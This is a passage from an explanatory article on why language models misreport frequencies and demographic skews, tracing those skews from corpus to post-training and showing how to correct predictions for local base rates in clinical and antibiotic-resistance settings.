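The same model, GPT-4o, did well when it could give the whole distribution at once. Error here is *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. For single answers, the error was between 30% and 74% on five tasks. When the model listed 20 examples or gave the probabilities, the error was never more than 5%. However, the prompts contained the target distribution, so describing it took little more than repeating the instruction.

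Other experiments found similar failures with more models. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 standard distributions, such as the bell curve. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the models failed every test. When each model produced all 1,000 values in one response, the median model passed 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%. These tests are strict. With 1,000 draws, a model asked to choose an option 70% of the time fails if it chooses it 74% of the time. But Gu and colleagues found failures too large to be explained by strict tests. They told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers on each call, with equal probability. If the models had done so, an attacker who watched the pattern and picked the least-inspected server would have succeeded about 75% of the time. Against the models' actual choices, the attacker would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the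 time.

The models seem to lack a source of randomness. When the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1, the larger models that Gu and colleagues tested correctly used it to make a choice with the requested probabilities. How far models stray from the requested probabilities also varies. On the even choice among five numbers, Jang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B gave its most common answer in 94% of calls and GPT-5.4 in 46%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for its successor.

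### Surveys that keep the ranking and lose the spread

Surveys are a more natural test, because the prompt does not contain the right shares. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. On average, 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real respondents. Using descriptions of people who had actually answered each question did not help. The model's answers for a single description should vary, even though one real person would give the same answer twice, because each description fits many thousands of Americans who disagree with one another.

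Moon and colleagues used an unpublished Korean survey from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In it, 52 people said which of three brands of instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions, and how many packs. Ten models answered the same questions. They did well on choice of brand, and the best model's shares had a correlation of 0.957 with the human shares across brands and promotions. Their answers on the number of packs were bunched too closely together. The best model's answers would have had to move by an average of 1.47 packs to match the human distribution for each promotion. Predicting the overall human distribution for every promotion was off by only 0.64 packs.

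The promotions changed people's answers only modestly, which makes that simple prediction hard to beat, and a sample of 52 people in their twenties is weak evidence about other buyers. The two surveys still suggest that when a model's answers stand in for a population's, they are likely to be more reliable about which option is most common than about the exact shares. If an assistant that simulates family doctors chooses physiotherapy 95% of the time, physiotherapy is probably a common choice among family doctors, but the real share could be 60%.

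Asking the models to reason first made the match slightly worse in the noodle survey. Moon and colleagues suggest that a written justification commits a model to one answer. That matters less for a recommendation, which doesn't have to reproduce a spread of answers.

### Asking for the distribution

Zhang and colleagues use a method they call *verbalized sampling*, in which they ask a model for several answers, usually five, and a probability for each. In one test, when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name one US state at a time, it repeatedly named states such as California and Texas. When it gave a distribution instead, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public training corpus. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, the method also produced a wider range of answers than asking directly, and almost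 all of them were correct.

Much of this benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request covered 92.8% of the correct answers, and also asking for probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. The surveys are a better test of whether the probabilities are accurate, which coverage does not measure. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for the distribution of the public's answers, the error fell from 46% to 22%. Its stated distributions were closer to the real answers than the simulated respondents were, even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were worst.

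For small models, asking for written probabilities may be no more accurate than sampling answers. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The probabilities it wrote out were as inaccurate as its draws. Training it to match requested distributions cut the figure for heads to 4.1%. The training also improved its accuracy on kinds of distribution it had not seen in training, though by less.

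Verbalized sampling can therefore restore variety and often gives a better estimate of a population, but the estimate may still not suit the purpose. An estimate close to RedPajama is close to corpus frequency, which is the wrong reference for a doctor who asks how common a disease is.

### What the frequency reveals about the model's information

An assistant that recommends physiotherapy in every run may still have information that favours other treatments for some patients. If it is maximising, meaning it always picks the option it rates highest, the count will not show how close each choice was. A poor match between the sampled answers and the target frequencies also does not imply that the model has poor information. Across the 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.008) between the error in GPT-4o's stated distributions and the error in its simulated answers.

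An assistant that states the right percentage may still give bad advice. It could correctly report that 5% of back-pain patients need a scan, yet recommend one to half of all back-pain patients. To find out what patients will be told, the hospital has to count how often the assistant recommends a scan.

Changes in how often the assistant recommends an option are more informative than the frequency itself. If recommendations of physiotherapy fall from 85% to 40% when the only change to the cases is that the pain has lasted a year, the assistant's answers depend on duration. The evaluator should check that the drop is larger than the differences caused by rewording the same case, since even reordering a list can change an answer. A clear drop still doesn't show where the pattern came from. The assistant could have got it from its training corpus, from post-training or from a guideline it retrieved.

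## Tracing a skew to its source

After measuring a skew, an evaluator has to find where it arose. The frequency of an option can change at any of the following steps. People write about only some of the conditions that patients have. Developers collect part of that writing as a corpus and train a base model on it. Post-training changes how the model answers, and the finished product adds instructions, settings and perhaps a library to retrieve from.

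Suppose an assistant suggests causes for headaches, and a hospital thinks it names brain tumours too often. In this invented example, somebody has managed to measure the ratio of migraines to brain tumours at every stage:

| Stage | How to measure it | Migraines for each brain tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Check clinic records | 1,000 |
| Corpus | Count passages about each cause | 5 |
| Base model | Sample its continuations of case notes | 4 |
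| Post-trained model | Sample its answers without retrieval | 20 |
| Finished assistant | Run the product as doctors use it | 10 |

The largest change, a factor of 200, happens before any training. Pre-training barely alters the ratio, post-training multiplies it by five, and the product's library then halves it. A hospital that compared only the corpus with the finished assistant would see the ratio rise from 5 to 10, and would miss two larger changes that partly cancel out. Tracing the skew doesn't settle whether it is a distortion, because the danger of missing a brain tumour may justify mentioning tumours more often than they occur.

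### What people write down

People mostly write about what is unusual or important, so text is a poor record of how often things happen. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. Software that extracts facts from text often relies on the assumption that people mention things about as often as they occur. Gordon and Van Durme questioned that assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) introduce the problem with the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". They attribute the bias to how people ordinarily talk, giving listeners the information they need and leaving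 out the obvious. For example, people describing a photograph of a cat and a dog don't add that it contains no parrots.

Medical writing is skewed in the same way, because a doctor may publish a case report after seeing a rare disease but not after seeing a cold. The number of articles about a disease is the number of cases multiplied by the number of articles per case. Suppose a common illness has a million cases and one article for every 10,000 of them, or 100 articles, while a rare disease has 200 cases and one article for every four, or 50 articles. The common illness then has 5,000 times as many cases but only twice as many articles. The extra coverage helps a doctor who wants to read about the rare disease, but a model that learned how likely each illness is from these article counts would suggest the rare one far too often.

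One can check for reporting bias by dividing each option's mentions by its real cases. If the ratios are similar, reporting bias has not changed the proportions. If one disease gets 2,500 times as many mentions per case as another, as in this example, reporting bias is a likely cause.

Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help, because the additional writers leave out the same things. Kamath and colleagues studied this in image captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale dataset, describe where one thing is in relation to another, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". Models trained on such captions were poor at spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, and larger models or datasets did not fix this. Asking caption writers for the missing information worked better. More detailed instructions produced two to three times as many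 captions with counts or spatial relations as an older dataset's instructions did for the same images. Training on captions collected this way improved the models. A hospital could similarly ask clinicians to write up some routine cases.

A reporting bias in the corpus does not always pass to the model, however. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared colour words in Wikipedia and a large collection of books with people's judgements of objects' colours. On most measures, the text matched people's judgements less well for objects that come in a single colour, presumably because writers see no need to mention it. Small language models of that period tended to exaggerate such gaps. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM were considerably better at naming an object's typical colour, and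 followed human judgements more closely than counts of colour words near the object's name would suggest. Both models are now outdated, but the result makes sense, because one sentence stating that ripe bananas are yellow can outweigh many mentions of green ones. A medical model could likewise learn how common colds are from a few statistical reports, even if its corpus contains thousands of articles on rare diseases.

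### What developers collect

Developers collect only some of what people write, and their choice of sources can change how often something appears in the training data. Hansen and colleagues searched the 100 words around each mention of a disease for a word for gender. They found one in 64% of mentions in books and 62% in Wikipedia, but in fewer than 5% on arXiv, a site for scientific papers. A corpus with more books and fewer papers would therefore link diseases to men or women much more often. Some material never reaches a public corpus, such as unpublished trials, private settlements and many court rulings.

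An evaluator can look for this kind of skew by counting how often each option appears in each source separately. If an option is common in one source and rare in the others, its overall frequency depends on how much of that source the developers included.

The counts also need checking. In the text that Hansen and colleagues studied, terms for Black people appeared near disease names more often than terms for white people did. But *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024; a different Chen from the back-pain study) reports that in another public corpus, The Pile, white people were the group mentioned most often for 87 of 89 diseases. The two teams used different texts, diseases and keywords, and neither could reliably distinguish "black" and "white" as racial terms from other uses, such as "white blood cells".

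Reading a sample of the passages shows how serious such errors are. Kamath and colleagues found words that might indicate counting in 8.8% of LAION captions. After checking 100 of these captions by hand, they concluded that only about 1.7% of all captions gave a count of something in the image, so the keyword search had overstated the frequency about fivefold.

### Comparing prevalence, corpus and model

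*Cross-Care* is unusual because it compares the corpus and the model with each other and with real prevalence. Chen and colleagues counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus of English text. They also looked for the real prevalence of each disease in each group. For more than two-thirds of the diseases, studies reported prevalence too differently to compare easily, and the researchers ended up with 15 diseases that had official US statistics.

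To find out which groups a model linked to a disease, they wrote ten sentence templates, for example one stating that patients with the disease are usually from a certain group in America. They averaged the model's scores for each group over the templates and ranked the groups. They then compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of groups:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

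The value of *τ* is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Five groups make ten pairs, so two rankings that agree on six pairs and disagree on four have a *τ* of 0.2.

The cleanest test used Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile. At every model size, their rankings barely correlated with real prevalence (*τ* near zero) for both race and gender. The rankings were usually closer to the corpus than to real prevalence, especially for gender, as one would expect if the models had learned from skewed text.

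But the models also often failed to match the corpus. For race, the group a model ranked highest was often not the one most mentioned with the disease. The models put Hispanic people second from last for almost all 89 diseases, while in the corpus Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of them. Pacific Islanders came last in both. Larger models generally matched the corpus less closely on gender than smaller ones did, and the match was no better for diseases the corpus mentioned more often. If the models simply mirrored the corpus, they should have matched it better in all these respects.

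Chen and colleagues also tested models whose training data they could not inspect, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5. The median *τ* between their rankings and real prevalence was −0.05, and the highest was 0.33. Neither post-training nor further training on medical text fixed the mismatch, though post-training did change the rankings in some cases. All the post-trained versions of the largest Llama 2 model shifted towards women and away from Black people when tested in English. Llama 2 and Mistral models tended to favour Black people in English and Spanish, and white people in Chinese and French. US prevalence does not depend on the language of the question, so at least some of these rankings came from something else. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not measure current assistants.

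For race, the near-zero match with prevalence is also weaker evidence of error than it looks. The official figures rank groups by the share of each group that has the disease, but a sentence about who the patients usually are describes each group's share of the patients, which also depends on the group's size. Suppose a disease affects 15% of Native Americans and 8% of white Americans. With the population shares that Hansen and colleagues cite, 0.68% and 57.84%, about 45 white people would have the disease for every Native American who does. A model that ranked white people first would be right about the patients but would disagree with the ranking by rates. The corpus counts have the same problem.

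The gender comparison avoids most of this, because there are about as many men as women. With only two groups, *τ* is either 1 or −1 for each disease, so an average near zero means the models ranked men and women correctly about as often as incorrectly. That is good evidence that these models had not learned the difference, or at least that the templates did not reveal it.

Some group names may also score low in any sentence because they are rare, which could explain why Pacific Islanders always came last. An evaluator can test for this by running the same templates without a disease and subtracting those scores from the original ones.

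### When the model and the corpus disagree

A model can even reverse a difference in its corpus. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested a 2019 model trained on notes from a single hospital to fill in missing words in clinical notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from these notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and hid a word. He compared the model's probabilities for words such as "refused" and "agitated" with those it gave when the patient was a white man. He then checked whether each difference matched the direction of the difference in the groups' real notes.

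Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to those in the corpus. These included 12 of the 15 differences for Black patients and 7 of the 8 for words about patients' part in their care, such as "requested" and "declined". The word "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes, yet the model assigned it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that rebalancing the training data would probably not be enough to remove such biases.

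The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Soetan calls the results amplification, but the test counts only differences that change direction, however small. "Agitated" counts as a contradiction although its rates in Black and white patients' notes were almost the same (4.6 and 4.4 per 10,000 words). The paper's tables list 17 significant results, not 32. The text samples also seem tiny. Every published rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, as expected from a sample of about 2,100 words. The rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000 words, in which "agitated" would have appeared six times.

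The word counts also ignore context, as Soetan acknowledges. Suppose "refused" is common in emergency notes for everyone, and Black patients have more emergency notes. The word will then be more common in their notes overall, but that doesn't justify a model making it more likely for a Black patient when completing a particular sentence. A fair check would compare similar sentences from the notes. The inserted descriptions may also be rare in real notes, which could make the model's response to them erratic. The audit is a good reason to check the direction of a skew, but it can't show how often models reverse the skew in their data.

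### How training can enlarge a skew

*Amplification* usually means that a model exaggerates a pattern in its corpus. In the invented physiotherapy example, 60% of passages named physiotherapy and the assistant recommended it in 85% of cases. The odds of physiotherapy rose from 1.5 in the passages to 5.7 in the recommendations, so the assistant amplified the skew by a factor of about 3.8. Some of this may come from the assistant choosing the most likely option.

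Hansen and colleagues found that the text they studied slightly overrepresented Asian people in mentions of hepatitis B, while the example patients generated by GPT-4, now an old model, greatly overrepresented them. They suggest that a model may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or link a group to a disease through something else, such as poverty. They also warn that exaggeration can make a true association harmful. For example, women are much more likely than men to have lupus, but a model that treats lupus as a disease only women get will fail male patients.

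Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, offer a mathematical account of how amplification can arise. They analyse recommendation systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer uses *attention* to decide how much weight to give each earlier item when it predicts the next one. It gives every item a score *s* and makes the item's weight proportional to exp(*s*). If option A appears *n*_A times and option B appears *n*_B times, A's share of the weight is

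*n*_A exp(*s*_A) / [*n*_A exp(*s*_A) + *n*_B exp(*s*_B)]

With 60 mentions of A, 40 of B and equal scores, A gets 60% of the weight. A's share rises to 71% if its score is 0.5 higher than B's, and to 80% if it is 1 higher.

Training can create this difference in scores. Each time A is the correct answer, training adjusts the model so that A gets a higher score in similar situations. A more common option gets more of these adjustments, so it gains an early lead, and the exponential then enlarges the lead. Han and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the ratio of A's weight to B's exceeds the ratio of their frequencies by a factor of at least

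exp[(*ηN*/*d*)(*p*_A *a*_A − *p*_B *a*_B) − *r*]

Here *η* is the size of each training step, *N* is the number of steps, *d* is the length of the vectors being compared, and *p* is an option's frequency. *a* measures how closely the current situation resembles those in which the option is usually correct, and *r* accounts for the effect of later training. If *a* is the same for both options and *r* is small, the assistant recommends the more common option at a rate higher than its frequency *p*.

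The proof covers a single attention component with a simplified training goal. It also assumes that later training does not fully undo the early lead. Han and colleagues support this assumption with earlier research but do not prove it. Other parts of a real model could weaken or strengthen the effect. The result therefore shows how amplification could happen when the data's only flaw is unequal frequencies, but not how large it is in a medical assistant. An evaluator who suspects amplification can compare the odds in the corpus with those in the base model, using cases where the text gives no reason to prefer either option.

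Han and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. When people follow a system's recommendations and developers retrain it on the resulting records, its recommendations can narrow over time, and rare options may disappear first. The same could happen if doctors follow an assistant's advice and their notes become part of its next training set. If the hospital kept a set of notes from before it started using the assistant, it could compare later notes with them.

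### The pull towards an ideal

Amplification makes a common answer more common, but a model can also move away from what is common towards what is desirable. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, describe a model's choices as part descriptive and part prescriptive, meaning that they reflect both what is usual and what the model treats as ideal. From a model's figures for the average (*A*), the ideal (*I*) and a spontaneous sample (*S*), they calculate

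*α* = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*)

A positive *α* means the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing *α* by the distance between *A* and *I* shows how strong the pull toward the ideal is. In GPT-4's answers about daily television, the sample had moved only 7% of the way to the ideal.

In the larger study, GPT-4's sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of 444 concepts, when chance alone would give about 222. In the experiment with an invented hobby, the average was 45 hours. GPT-4's samples averaged 36.5 hours when low numbers earned good grades and 46.7 when high numbers did. The samples did not shift significantly when grades were random or absent, so the grades probably caused the shifts, although the downward shift was much larger than the upward one. Telling the model to avoid the bias did not remove it.

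In the same study, GPT-4 acted as a doctor and assigned recovery times to patients. In 26 of 35 cases, the time differed from the average in the direction of the model's ideal, which usually meant a quicker recovery. A hospital that used these times to plan its beds would have too few. This skew toward the ideal is an error in a prediction, but it may suit a recommendation if the model's ideal is good for the patient.

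Sivaprasad and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama models and found that the pull toward ideals was already present in the base models and that post-training strengthened it. One likely reason is that the corpus contains a lot of advice about what people ought to do. A summary of the research, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), still lists the origin of these ideals as an open question. All the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect sizes may differ in current models.

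The most direct way to check whether post-training caused a skew is to compare the base model with its post-trained version on the same cases. Jang and colleagues used this comparison to trace the collapse onto a single answer back to post-training. Base models often continue a question instead of answering it, so the evaluator should write the cases as text to complete, such as a clinic note that breaks off before the treatment, and give both versions the same text.

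### Testing whether a model only mirrors its data

A company may answer a complaint about a skew by saying that its assistant only mirrors its data. This claim is testable, and it has failed several tests. Pythia's and Mamba's outputs about race often did not match The Pile, the only data they had trained on. GPT-4's example patients with tuberculosis also did not match the public corpus that Hansen and colleagues used as a stand-in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data.

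A match between model and corpus would not prove the claim either. Both may agree with real prevalence, and the model may have learned that prevalence from a few statistical reports rather than from how often people mention each disease. The best test is to change the data and see whether the model changes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* reports such a test on small models, which favoured a falsehood more strongly as its share of the text grew. Few hospitals could retrain a large model to repeat the experiment, and developers rarely disclose their corpora.

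A hospital can still test the parts of the product it controls. It can run the same cases with retrieval turned off, then with half of the passages about physiotherapy removed from the library. If the product recommends physiotherapy less often, the library caused part of the skew. The hospital can also change the standing instructions, the temperature, or the language of the cases, making one change at a time and running the cases enough times to tell a real difference from noise.

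Any skew that remains after these tests probably comes from the model itself, and the hospital will need the developer's help to trace it further. It can ask for counts from each source in the corpus, with a sample of passages checked by hand, and for results from the base and post-trained models on the same cases. Adding accounts of routine cases may help if the skew comes from what people wrote, but it may do little if post-training created it. In that case, the developer should look at which answers its raters rewarded.

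## Adjusting for a population the corpus does not represent

A hospital that traces a skew to the training data usually can't change that data. It can still correct the assistant's probabilities if the only fault is that a disease was more or less common in the training cases than among the hospital's patients. In this situation, called *prior shift*, base rates differ but each condition presents the same way in both groups. Flores and colleagues note that developers often create prior shift on purpose by training medical models on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than clinics see.

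### Replacing one base rate with another

The correction is easiest to derive in odds. The odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds of disease given the findings = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier the findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. Under prior shift it is the same everywhere, and only the base rate changes. So the hospital divides the model's odds by the training odds, which leaves the strength of the patient's evidence, and multiplies by the local odds. Taking logarithms turns this into addition and subtraction. With logit(*p*) = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)],

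logit(*p*_local) = logit(*p*_model) − logit(*π*_train) + logit(*π*_local)

where *π*_train and *π*_local are the two base rates.

Suppose a disease makes up 30% of the training cases and 1% of a clinic's patients, and a patient has findings that are ten times likelier with the disease. At the training rate, the odds are 0.43 × 10 = 4.3, a probability of 81%. At the clinic's rate, they are 0.0101 × 10 = 0.101, a probability of 9%. To see what this does to recommendations, suppose also that half of the people with the disease have the findings and 5% of the others do:

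| | Probability of disease at a 30% base rate | Probability of disease at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Findings present | 81% | 9% |
| Findings absent | 18% | 0.5% |

Of 10,000 patients at the clinic, 100 have the disease. The findings appear in 50 of those 100 and in 495 of the healthy patients. Suppose the assistant recommends treatment when the probability of disease is above 50% and a test when it is between 5% and 50%, thresholds that depend on how bad each mistake is. Without the correction, it recommends treatment for the 545 patients with the findings, 495 of whom are healthy, and a test for everyone else. With the correction, it recommends a test for those 545 and nothing for the others.

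The correction adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, so it never changes how a model ranks patients and can't help a model that doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The result depends heavily on the local rate. If the clinic's true rate is 2%, the result should have been 17% instead of 9%.

### Why antibiotic choice should follow local resistance

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic 24 to 72 hours before the laboratory can report which drugs will work. A trial can show that a drug cures infections with susceptible bacteria, but a patient's chance of having such bacteria depends on the local strains. An assistant that relied on the literature would use resistance rates from other hospitals and earlier years. The patient may get a drug that does nothing if the assistant underestimates resistance, while overestimating it gives patients broad-spectrum drugs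 they don't need, which encourages more resistance.

Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, trained models to predict antibiotic resistance from 7.5 million observations at four US academic medical centres. Each observation pairs bacteria grown from a patient's sample with an antibiotic. The models are collections of decision trees, not language models, and they use health records. Resistance at the four centres differed from national estimates in both directions. There, 54.3% of *Enterococcus faecium* samples were resistant to vancomycin, compared with about 30% nationally, while 34.0% of *Staphylococcus aureus* samples were resistant to methicillin-type drugs, compared with about 43% nationally.

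The ARMD-Predict web application lets a hospital enter its own resistance rate, for example from its *antibiogram*, a table of how often local bacteria resist each drug, and corrects the prediction with the log-odds formula above. The researchers tested this correction by holding out each of four centres in turn and applying models trained on the other three. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The correction reduced the error in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the average across all 20 fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In the five comparisons where the base rates differed by at least three percentage points, it reduced the error in four, and the average fell from 0.061 to 0.037.

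The correction produced a larger gain in a simulation, cutting the median error from 0.20 to 0.06 at a local resistance rate of 40%. But the researchers created that rate by resampling patients while keeping the models' scores within the resistant and susceptible groups unchanged, so the formula's assumption was guaranteed to hold. The tests on real centres are better evidence, although they used each centre's actual resistance rate for the period, which a hospital would have to estimate from past records. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues describe the application as a research prototype that doctors should not use for treatment decisions.

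A hospital-wide rate can also hide large differences. In one study that they cite, the share of *E. coli* susceptible to ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% between hospital units. It is tempting to enter the unit's own rate, but if the model already uses the unit as an input, this counts the same information twice. (Whether a patient's race or sex may set the base rate is partly a question of fairness.)

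### When a condition presents differently

The formula assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both places, and that patients without it do too. This assumption can fail for several common reasons.

The likelihood ratio can change with the severity of the disease. A specialist hospital sees advanced cases with obvious signs, while a family clinic sees the same disease earlier. If only 20% of the clinic's sick patients have the findings, instead of 50%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 4, and the 9% in the example should be 4%. Referral may also make a likelihood ratio measured at the hospital too low for a walk-in clinic. Family doctors refer people because of worrying findings, so those findings are common even among referred patients who don't have the disease. Testing habits can distort the base rate. If doctors send samples to the laboratory only after a first antibiotic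 has failed, the recorded resistance rate will be too high for new patients.

The correction can also do harm when the model's inputs already account for the difference in base rates. Suppose a disease affects 2% of younger people and 10% of older people everywhere, and a model that takes age as an input was trained on equal numbers of both. The base rate is 6% in the training data and 9.2% at a clinic where 90% of patients are older. The model's estimate of 10% for an older patient is already right, but the correction would raise it to 15%.

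*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) shows that correcting for prevalence, when a marker is used to predict future disease, assumes that the marker's *sensitivity* (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and *specificity* (the share of people without it whom it clears) stay the same across populations. In the paper's model, a disease results from the marker together with other causes, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same only if all these causes vary between populations in a very particular way.

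Sadatsafavi and colleagues give the example of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the first population, 10.9% of people develop the disease, including 30% of carriers. In the second, 17.6% do, including 40% of carriers. Someone who knew only the new overall rate could leave the carriers' risk at 30%, or apply the usual correction and get 42.9%, which is too high but much closer to the actual 40%. They propose assuming instead that the variant and the other causes all became more common by the same odds ratio, which gives 38.2%. No method was best in all their simulations. When the causes tended to rise and fall together, the usual correction lost less information than making no correction, and their own method lost less still. This suggests that the usual correction is a reasonable default when a hospital knows only its local rate, unless the model's inputs already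 explain the difference.

A hospital that suspects more than a change in base rates needs local cases with confirmed outcomes. What it should re-estimate depends on what has changed. If the evidence is stronger or weaker across the board, it can fit

logit(*p*_local) = *a* + *b* logit(*p*_model)

to those cases. The prior-shift formula is the special case in which *b* is 1. A value of *b* below 1 means that the model's evidence should count for less. If particular findings have changed, the hospital has to measure how often they occur in its patients with and without the disease, or have the model retrained. If testing habits differ, it needs a new base rate from a sample of patients whom doctors tested regardless of their symptoms.

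### When nobody knows the training base rate

The formula subtracts the training base rate. A developer can look up this rate for a model trained on labelled cases, but a general language model has no such rate. Corpus frequency is a poor substitute, because models often don't reproduce the frequencies in their corpora.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) use a model's average prediction over a set of development cases as its *implicit prior*. For a calibrated model, this average equals the base rate of those cases. Their method also estimates the new base rates from unlabelled cases. They tested it on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, using text classification tasks outside medicine. It lowered calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the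 two tasks where Jev's error was highest, but had no statistically significant effect on the other three. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the error much more.

Knowing the true local rate doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities either. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined predictions of whether AI agents would succeed at tasks. Correcting for each agent's actual failure rate cut the overall calibration gap for failures from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but gaps of more than 10 points remained for two agents.

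### An audit of lung cancer triage

A correction that gets the average right can still send the wrong patients home. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within 24 months. They trained the models on one group of patients and applied them to 123 patients from another group with a lower death rate. Of those 123 patients, 28 died within 24 months.

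The triage system gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, which can contain survival, death, both or neither. It releases a patient without human review only if the set contains survival alone. Li and colleagues repeatedly divided the 123 patients at random into three parts. They used 31 patients to correct the predictions, adding a constant to every patient's log-odds so that the average predicted risk matched the observed death rate. This correction doesn't require knowing the training base rate. They used another 31 to choose a threshold meant to make the sets include the true outcome for about 90% of patients, and tested the system on the remaining 61.

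With a model based on clinical data, the system sent every patient for review before the correction and 42.5% after it. But the corrected system released without review, on average, 39% of the patients who died within 24 months. The standard check did not reveal this, because the share of patients whose prediction set contained the true outcome barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. Only about 23% of the patients died, so a system could miss 44% of the deaths and still include the right outcome for 90% of patients.

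The uncorrected system was safe only because it saved no work. With or without the correction, a second model, based on features of scans, gave almost identical results and released about 41% of the patients who died, so the correction is not the only possible cause of such releases. With the clinical model, setting a separate threshold for deaths reduced the releases to 1.7% of those who died, but sent 95.6% of patients back for review. The review rate was high partly because this method needs at least nine deaths to set a usable threshold, and a group of 31 patients contained about seven on average.

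With only 28 deaths, the figures varied widely between random divisions, so 39% is a rough estimate for one model and one group of patients. Still, a hospital that corrects a triage system should count how many seriously ill patients the system releases, which requires enough local cases with known outcomes.

### Telling a language model about the local population

The simplest approach would be to state the local base rate in the prompt and let the language model adjust. Just naming the place is not enough. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, gave two small open models the records of people in Bangladesh and changed only the country named in the prompt. They used 156 people whom both models had classified correctly for chronic kidney disease when the prompt named Bangladesh. Qwen3 8B still identified all 65 of them who had the disease when the prompt named India or Spain,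 but only 50 when it named Norway or Iceland.

Qwen3's drop for Norway may not be a sensible response to a lower base rate, because the model also missed more cases when the prompt named Tonga or Mauritius, where the disease is relatively common. Across countries, its answers did not consistently follow real prevalence. Mistral 7B barely changed its answers for people with the disease, but when the prompt named the United Arab Emirates, it wrongly diagnosed 20 of the 91 people without the disease. Munira and Kabir kept only people whom both models had initially got right, so any change had to be an error, and the experiment can't show whether naming a country also fixes some mistakes.

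Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*, asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the clinical evidence fixed and told the model that its previous estimate for this patient had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Changing the stated previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, on drugs that raise blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points.

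If the supplied number had been a base rate, Bayes' rule would require the estimate to move 80 points when the evidence favours neither outcome. A move of 26 points would be right only if the evidence were strong, about 25 times more likely under one outcome than the other. But the number was presented as an earlier estimate for the same patient, which would normally draw on some of the same evidence, so a smaller response could be reasonable. The direction of the response is easier to judge. The new estimate rose or stayed the same as the supplied risk rose in only 70.4% of cases. In the rest, it fell at some point, which is hard to justify whether the number is treated as a base rate or an earlier estimate.

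Zeng and Zhang also tried improving the instructions in a related test where the model saw its own real earlier estimates. Asking it to assess the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong, reduced that estimate's influence by less than 1.5 points. Neither instruction made the predictions more accurate, and the warning made them slightly less accurate.

Neither experiment gave a model a local base rate. Both tested small models, so larger current models may do better. A hospital can check its own assistant by running the same cases with stated base rates of 30% and 1% and asking for a probability each time. The odds should fall by a factor of about 42, which turns a probability of 81% into about 9%.

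### When a separate calculation is safer

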